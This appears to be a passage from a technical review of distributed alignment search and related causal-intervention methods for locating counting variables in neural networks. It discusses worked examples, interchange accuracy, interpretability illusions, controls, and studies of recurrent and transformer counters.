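Q is a rotation that expresses a vector in new coordinates. D is a matrix with a 1 on its diagonal for each coordinate to copy and a 0 everywhere else, so 1 − D keeps the remaining coordinates. Q⁻¹ rotates the result back. The source comes from the clean run in denoising and from the corrupted run in noising.

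Suppose a vector has only two numbers. The network stores the count along the direction (0.6, 0.8) and the kind of fruit along the perpendicular direction (−0.8, 0.6), with 1 for apples and −1 for oranges. The vectors for three apples and seven oranges are then

target = 3 × (0.6, 0.8) + 1 × (−0.8, 0.6) = (1, 3)

source = 7 × (0.6, 0.8) − 1 × (−0.8, 0.6) = (5, 5)

After rotation, the target is (3, 1) and the source is (7, −1). Copying the source's first coordinate into the target gives (7, 1), and rotating back gives (3.4, 6.2), which is the vector for seven apples.

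| Copied from the source | New vector | Count | Fruit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 3) | 3 | 1 |
| Whole vector | (5, 5) | 7 | −1 |
| First number only | (5, 3) | 5.4 | −2.2 |
| Second number only | (1, 5) | 4.6 | 2.2 |
| Count direction | (3.4, 6.2) | 7 | 1 |

Copying either number by itself gives the wrong count and a value for the fruit that no real list produces. Geiger and colleagues found the same problem in a tiny network that checks whether two inputs are both true. Swapping one of its two neurons gave the wrong answer, but rotating the neurons' activations by 20 degrees and then swapping one coordinate gave the right one.

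### Learning the subspace

In a real model nobody knows Q in advance. DAS learns it from the answers that a hypothesis predicts:

1. Write down an algorithm that the network might follow, with a variable for the total.
2. Choose two inputs. Run the algorithm on the target input, but give the variable the value it has on the source input. The result is the counterfactual answer.
3. Run the network on the same two inputs and swap a fixed number of rotated coordinates.
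4. Adjust Q by gradient descent so that the network gives the counterfactual answer a higher probability. The network's own weights stay fixed.
5. Repeat with many pairs, then test the finished Q on new pairs.

Interchange accuracy is the fraction of swaps after which the network gives the counterfactual answer. It needs a baseline, because a swap that has no effect still counts as correct whenever the counterfactual answer equals the original one. For counts, the test pairs should have different totals.

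Geiger and colleagues first applied DAS to a small network that classified whether the objects matched in both of two pairs or in neither. DAS found subspaces for "the first pair matches" and "the second pair matches" with 100% interchange accuracy, compared with 60% for the best result from searching through groups of neurons.

They then tested whether a learned subspace held a relation or the identities of the things it relates. In the small network, a second rotation inside the subspace could not isolate the identity of the first object. In BERT, a language model they had trained to judge whether one sentence implies another, DAS found a subspace for "this word implies that word", again with 100% accuracy, but a second rotation split it almost perfectly into the identities of the two words.

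A subspace for a total needs the same check. In the apple lists, a subspace at the last word might transfer the answer because it holds the length of the list and the number of pears, and later layers subtract the second from the first. Interchange accuracy would be just as high as if the subspace held the number of apples.

Standard DAS requires the researcher to choose how many coordinates to swap. Boundless DAS, which Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) present in *Interpretability at Scale*, learns this number instead. It starts with a soft boundary that swaps some coordinates partially, then sharpens the boundary during training until it swaps each coordinate fully or not at all. They tested it on Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model, using a task where the model judged whether a price fell between two limits and was right 85% of the time. Hypotheses in which the model checks the limits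 separately reached an interchange accuracy of at least 0.85. Two rival hypotheses peaked at about 0.72. A random rotation scored about 0.60 for those two, so even a hypothesis that fits badly can beat chance.

### From one position to several

Wu and colleagues trained a separate rotation for each position and layer. Geiger and colleagues searched only one token in BERT because a rotation across all tokens would have been too large. For seven words with vectors of 4,096 numbers, the full rotation matrix Q would have about 822 million entries. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods of this kind, uses a smaller matrix for single vectors by learning only the directions to be swapped. For the seven words together, each direction would have 28,672 numbers.

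There are several ways to set up a swap for a total:

- Swapping at one position assumes that this position holds enough of the total to change the answer. This suits a running total at the last item, but it moves only one share or one copy.
- A shared subspace at every position assumes that all positions store their numbers along the same directions. This is plausible for shares of identical words. It is less certain for copies at words, commas and the question, which may come from different attention heads.
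- A separate subspace for each position drops that assumption, but it has more numbers to learn and so more room to fit accidents in the training pairs.
- A pooled span combines several tokens into one vector before the swap. It assumes that only the combined value matters.

Earlier work has used two of these designs for other quantities. According to *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026), Tigges and colleagues patched one sentiment direction at every position of a layer. In *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026) learned single directions for grammatical features such as singular and plural, and pooled the tokens when a phrase had more than one. As a control, they kept the phrases but replaced the verbs with unrelated words, so that "man" went with "dog" and "men" with "run".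 A direction for grammatical number should have little effect on the choice between these words, and their direction transferred to the control much less than to real verbs in other languages.

The table gives the predicted answer when a perfect count subspace moves from the seven-apple list into the three-apple list, just before the answer position reads the words. For the pooled span, we assume the swap changes the average of the seven words and adds that change to each word.

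| Where the swap takes place | Shares, summed | Running totals, last one read | Copies, even weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second word | 4 | 3 | 3.6 |
| Seventh word | 3 | 7 | 3.6 |
| Last three words | 3 | 7 | 4.7 |
| All seven words, shared or separate subspaces | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Pooled span | 7 | 6.1 | 7 |

Swapping at all seven words gives 7 in every case, so high interchange accuracy for that swap shows that the subspaces carry the count but doesn't show how it is divided among the words. The pooled swap gives the wrong count when the words hold running totals. The totals average 4 in the clean list and 6/7 in the corrupted one, so the swap adds about 3.1 at each word and the last word ends up with 6.1. A model that rounds would answer 6, and the researcher could wrongly conclude that the span holds no count.

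Redundancy affects DAS training as well as testing. DAS usually draws its pairs at random, so it swaps from longer lists into shorter ones about as often as the reverse, and its score mixes denoising with noising. If several positions hold copies of the count and attention puts most of its weight on the largest, swapping one copy would succeed when the source count is higher and fail when it is lower. Interchange accuracy would then be about 0.5 even if the subspace were exactly right, so papers should report accuracy separately for swaps that raise the count and swaps that lower it.

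Training all positions together on upward swaps alone has the opposite weakness, because once the subspace at one position restores the answer, the loss is nearly zero and the subspaces at the other positions get little training signal. Downward swaps provide that signal, since the answer can fall only if the swap reaches every copy.

We can also use a subspace to move a number between different places in a list, which helps to distinguish ways of counting. For example, we can copy the number at the last of seven apples into the third of five apples while the model is still processing the list. If each word adds one to the total before it, the last two apples raise the 7 to 9. If the third apple holds only its share of the total, the swap replaces a 1 with a 1 and the answer stays at 5. The answer also stays at 5 if every word works out its own running total from the original list. This is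 the subspace version of the continued-counting test that Hasani and colleagues ran with whole vectors.

### Choosing the positions automatically

All of these designs require the researcher to choose where to look. *HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trains a second network to choose this instead. Given a description such as "the country of a city", the network reads the internal vectors of Llama3-8B on both prompts, pairs tokens in one prompt with tokens in the other, and produces a subspace in which to swap each pair's vectors.

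The HyperDAS paper tests its method on RAVEL, a benchmark that measures whether a swap can change one attribute of an entity, such as a city's country, without changing others, such as its language. HyperDAS scored 84.7 on average, compared with 76.0 for a version of DAS that always used the entity's last token. HyperDAS picked more than one token 53% of the time.

Some of the gain may come from choosing different places in the two prompts. For three-token city names, HyperDAS usually took information from the last token of one name and wrote it into the second-last token of the other. When Sun and colleagues trained a version that treated both prompts alike, the average fell to 76.9, barely above the older method. A place that stores an attribute should work for both reading and writing, so the lower figure is probably the better measure of how well the method finds where the model stores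 it.

They also worried that a network this powerful could inject information into the model instead of finding it there. During training, HyperDAS can blend several tokens, and without a penalty it copied one source token into most of the target sentence. So at test time, they allowed each source token to fill at most one target token.

This rule still permits a set of positions, so the method could in principle search for a distributed total, although RAVEL tests facts about entities. But the training rewards any set that changes the answer. If five positions held copies of the total and changing one was enough, HyperDAS could select only that one. Noising the selected set would then show whether other copies remained.

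### Counting in recurrent networks

The most detailed use of DAS on counts is in small networks trained from scratch. In *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025) gave networks a series of 1 to 20 items followed by a trigger token. The networks, which never saw a numeral, then had to produce the same number of response tokens and an end marker. The researchers left series of 4, 9, 14 and 17 items out of training and analysed only networks with more than 99% accuracy.

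They compared three algorithms. The first keeps one count, which goes up with each item and down with each response, and stops when the count reaches zero. The second counts items and responses separately and stops when the two counts are equal. The third stores no total. At every step it recomputes the total from all the tokens so far, counting each item as +1 and each response as −1.

Each swap pairs points in two different sequences. In one example, the target sequence so far contains one item, the trigger and one response, so the end marker comes next. The source sequence so far contains three items. If the network uses a single count, moving the 3 into the target should make the network produce three more responses before the end marker. A trial counts as correct only if the network correctly predicts every later token that the algorithm determines.

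Recurrent networks read one token at a time and carry everything they retain in a single state from step to step. Grant and colleagues trained two kinds, GRUs and LSTMs, and obtained these interchange accuracies with a rotation:

| Network | Variable | Items and responses use different tokens | Items and responses use the same token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | One count, up then down | 0.95 | 0.37 |
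| GRU | Separate count of items | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| LSTM | One count, up then down | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| LSTM | Separate count of items | 0.54 | 0.86 |

When items and responses use different tokens, the single count clearly fits best. The network uses the same directions for counting up and counting down, and a separate subspace records the current phase, with accuracies of 0.94 in GRUs and 0.99 in LSTMs.

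The choice of subspace to swap mattered. In a small LSTM, two neurons visibly rose and fell with the count, but swapping them gave the predicted behaviour only 40% of the time. The count was also less exact than a variable in a computer program. In the GRUs, swaps failed more often for larger numbers and for larger differences between source and target. Grant and colleagues call such variables graded.

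The GRUs that saw the same token in both phases are an exception. Neither algorithm fitted them with a rotation. When the researchers allowed any invertible linear map, which can stretch and skew the space as well as rotate it, the single count reached 0.99. But the separate counts of items and responses also reached 0.97 and 0.98, so the scores did not show which algorithm the GRUs used.

### Recounting in shallow transformers

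A transformer can attend to every earlier token, so it doesn't have to store the past in one vector. Grant and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with one attention head per layer on the same task. At a random step, they replaced the first layer's entire output vector at the latest position with one from another series. In 96.4% of trials, the networks behaved as they would have without the replacement. In a second version of the task, with blank tokens scattered among the items, the figure was 94.9%.

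In a two-layer transformer, the first layer's output is the only intermediate state that later positions can read. If the network had been passing a total along through the latest position, it should have continued from the false total, but it didn't. DAS also found little support for a single running count, which had an interchange accuracy of only 0.13, or 0.12 when items and responses used the same token.

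They then tested the third algorithm by swapping each token's value (+1 or −1) in the vectors that enter the first layer. Interchange accuracy was 0.800. One reason it was not higher is that, without blank tokens, the network could infer the count from a token's position. For networks trained with blanks, the paper's main text gives an accuracy of 0.935, but its appendix lists the same figure under the task that uses one token for both items and responses.

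A high score for this variable is less surprising than a high score for a total, because each position holds only its own token before the first layer, and swapping its value is close to editing the input. The result supports the idea that the model sums separate contributions, but the subspace holds only a share of the count, and the total appears only when attention combines the shares.

Grant and colleagues worked out the arithmetic for a still simpler case, with one layer, no information about position and no trigger token. At a response token, attention computes

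(s₁v₁ + s₂v₂ + … + sₙvₙ) / (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ)

where v is what attention reads from a token and s is the token's unnormalised weight. To imitate one more response, they added another sv for a response token to the top and another s to the bottom. With equal weights, three items and two responses give (3 − 2)/5 = 0.2. An extra response gives 0/6 = 0, and the network should stop. Edits of this kind moved the end marker to the predicted place with 100% accuracy.

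The algebra explains the perfect score, since the edited attention output in such a network is identical to the one for a real series with another response in it. The experiment therefore confirms that the count enters through this sum and makes a second mechanism unlikely.

They also prove that two layers cannot pass a total along a series, because each step from one item to the next needs another layer. The proof concerns totals that grow one item at a time. The tree that Li and colleagues found instead joins blocks that double in size, so it could cover 20 items in five layers.

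### Running counter or recomputation

Hasani and colleagues found the apparent opposite in Qwen2.5 7B. When they inserted a false total into a list of fruit, the model continued counting from it. The two results conflict only if all transformers must count the same way, and the studies differ in at least three respects that could matter.

The most obvious limit on a running total is the model's depth. In Qwen2.5 7B, each higher number became readable roughly 1.4 layers after the one before it, so the model's 28 layers would allow a running total over about 17 items. But a model with enough layers to keep a running total may not keep one. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, mostly adds up the characters in a line afresh at each token.

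The tasks also favour different methods. Grant and colleagues' networks only have to detect when items and responses cancel out. Attention returns an average, and a total of zero gives an average of zero at any sequence length, so the network never has to turn the average back into a total. Qwen2.5 has to output the number itself, which is easier from a running total at the last item than from an average of shares. I find this explanation at least as persuasive as depth, because it explains why recounting would suit even a deeper network trained on the matching task.

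Prompt order explains differences within Qwen2.5 better than differences between the studies. The false total carried over in most cases when the question came before the list, but rarely when it came after. A network trained on only one task is in much the same situation as a model given the question first. If prompt order explained the differences between the studies, the small transformers would have a running counter, but they don't.

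The tests also differ, because Grant and colleagues replaced the vector at only one position. In Qwen2.5, replacing a single item also failed to make the model continue from the false total. It did so only when the patch covered two items and the comma between them. The single-position test alone would have made Qwen2.5 look like a model that recounts. The proof makes up for this weakness in a two-layer network, but nothing makes up for it in a deep one.

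A readout can't settle the dispute either, because a total could be readable at every item even if each position computed its own.

Training transformers of 2, 4, 8 and 16 layers on both tasks would separate the effect of depth from the effect of the task. In each network, the researcher could swap the count subspace at the latest position, then at the latest two positions together, then at the latest three, and see whether the network continues from the new number.

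### Subspaces that work for the wrong reason

A swap can produce the predicted answer through a subspace that the model does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this follows from the algebra. Suppose the first coordinate of a vector differs between the two runs, but no later layer reads it. Later layers do read the second coordinate, but it is 0 in both runs. With counts of 7 and 3, the vectors are

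source = (7, 0)

target = (3, 0)

Copying the whole vector has no effect on the output. Swapping only the component along the diagonal between the two coordinates splits the difference of 4 evenly between them, so the patched vector becomes (5, 2). Neither run produced the 2 in the second coordinate, and later layers respond to it. DAS rewards this kind of direction because it changes the answer.

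Makelov and colleagues found a real case of this problem in the indirect object task. DAS found a direction inside an MLP that seemed to encode the order of the names, although earlier work had found that this MLP contributed almost nothing. MLPs are especially prone to the problem because many directions in their internal activations have no effect on their output. Makelov and colleagues argue that the residual stream is less prone to it, and they found a direction there that passed further tests.

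In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that the definition of an illusion is too broad because it can also include intuitive and desirable explanations. They attribute the cases found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their subspaces.

Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the same algebra describes a component with two active subspaces whose effects cancel, but they consider it implausible that so many MLP layers would contain such pairs. The counterweights that Ahmad and colleagues describe make opposition between parts of a network seem less unusual, although those were separate components, not directions within one vector.

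A researcher can test a subspace by splitting it into the part that later layers use and the part they don't, then swapping only the part they use. In the example, this replaces a 0 with another 0, so the effect disappears. If the direction carried the count, the effect would remain.

### Effects larger than the whole vector's

Swapping the whole vector at the same positions is a useful reference because it requires no training. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts of a vector add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest moves the output in the opposite direction. In a small Qwen model that judged film reviews, a DAS direction in the last vector before the output moved the answer 3.0 times as far as replacing the entire input did. The rest of the vector must therefore have contributed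 about −2.0 times the effect of replacing the input.

The training objective caused most of this excess. DAS is normally rewarded for making the counterfactual answer ever more probable, so it selects directions whose effect exceeds that of replacing the input. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained it to match the effect of replacing the input, it came close to that effect across fourteen models. Tigges and colleagues' earlier sentiment direction scored 109.8% when patched at every position, compared with 100% for the whole vectors.

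They also found that, inside the network, DAS had an effect at some places where swapping the whole vector had no significant effect, mostly because the swap changed where later layers attended. This is more worrying for a map of positions, because a researcher who trained a subspace at each word of a list could find "the count" at words the model doesn't use for it.

The logit difference would show the overshoot, but interchange accuracy can miss it because an answer that has already changed to 7 cannot become more correct. The expected count can also miss it, because more confidence in 7 brings the average closer to 7 but not beyond it.

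### Maps that fit any hypothesis

A good fit is weaker evidence when the method can transform the activation space more freely. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) replaces the rotation with more complex maps. When the maps were complex enough, interchange accuracy was nearly perfect in every model tested, including models that could not do the task. Linear maps came close to this accuracy only in the fully trained model.

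In a large network, a learned rotation can also raise interchange accuracy even if the network hasn't learned the task. Geiger and colleagues applied DAS to an untrained network that performed at chance. DAS found nothing when the hidden layer was small, but interchange accuracy rose when the layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input. An untrained copy of the model is therefore a sensible control, particularly when the swap covers many positions, because DAS then has many more coordinates to search.

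Testing rival hypotheses is another control, provided the test data can distinguish them. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026) considered three ways a model might choose a pronoun for, say, a technician. It could use the pronoun given earlier for that person, the most recent pronoun in the text, or the stereotype for the job. Boundless DAS found a working subspace for each. In Llama-3.1-8B, the interchange accuracies were 0.78, 0.78 and 0.74.

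Trinley and colleagues then froze each rotation and tested it on data designed to isolate the other mechanisms. In Qwen2.5-7B, the rotation for the most recent pronoun scored 0.90 on its own data, while the other two scored 0.32 and 0.39 on the same data. But on the data that isolate the stereotype, the rotation for the person's given pronoun scored 0.94 and the stereotype rotation scored 0.81. They conclude that those two largely overlap.

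In a list of identical apples, each item's position equals the count so far, so a subspace for position would look like one for the count. The list therefore needs other items, such as pears, to separate the two, as the blank tokens did for Grant and colleagues.

### When the swap fails

Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, looked for the carry in multi-digit addition, the 1 that passes from one column to the next. Dalton studied Olmo-3-7B at three successive stages of its later training, but probed and patched the carry only at the first and last. Before the model wrote its reasoning, a linear probe predicted the incoming carry correctly 71% to 74% of the time, compared with 57% for always guessing the more common value.

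Dalton trained Boundless DAS on 1,024 pairs of four-digit problems in which changing the carry should alter exactly one digit of the answer. On 64 new pairs, the swap produced the predicted answer for one pair (1.6%) at the first stage and eight (12.5%) at the last. The learned subspaces were hardly selective, since each covered about half of the vector's 4,096 dimensions.

Accuracy was also low, at 3.1% and 9.4%, on the separate pairs that Dalton used to choose between training runs. So the method had not found a subspace that worked beyond its training pairs, and bad luck with the final 64 pairs can't explain the result. The score is strict, because one wrong digit makes the whole answer wrong, but even the target digit changed as predicted in only 1.6% and 14.1% of cases.

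The swap covered one position in one layer, so the carry could still be spread over several tokens, as Dalton acknowledges. Copying whole vectors at the eight tokens before the calculation did no better at producing the predicted answer. That makes a carry spread over just those tokens less likely, but the vectors were copied at a late layer, and the model may already have used the carry by then.

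Recomputation would also explain the failure. The digits of the problem remain in the prompt, and a model that computes each carry from them where it is used would be unaffected by a false carry, just as the two-layer transformers were unaffected by a false count. Replacing the vectors at the previous column's digits, first alone and then together with the vectors at those eight tokens, would help distinguish the two explanations.
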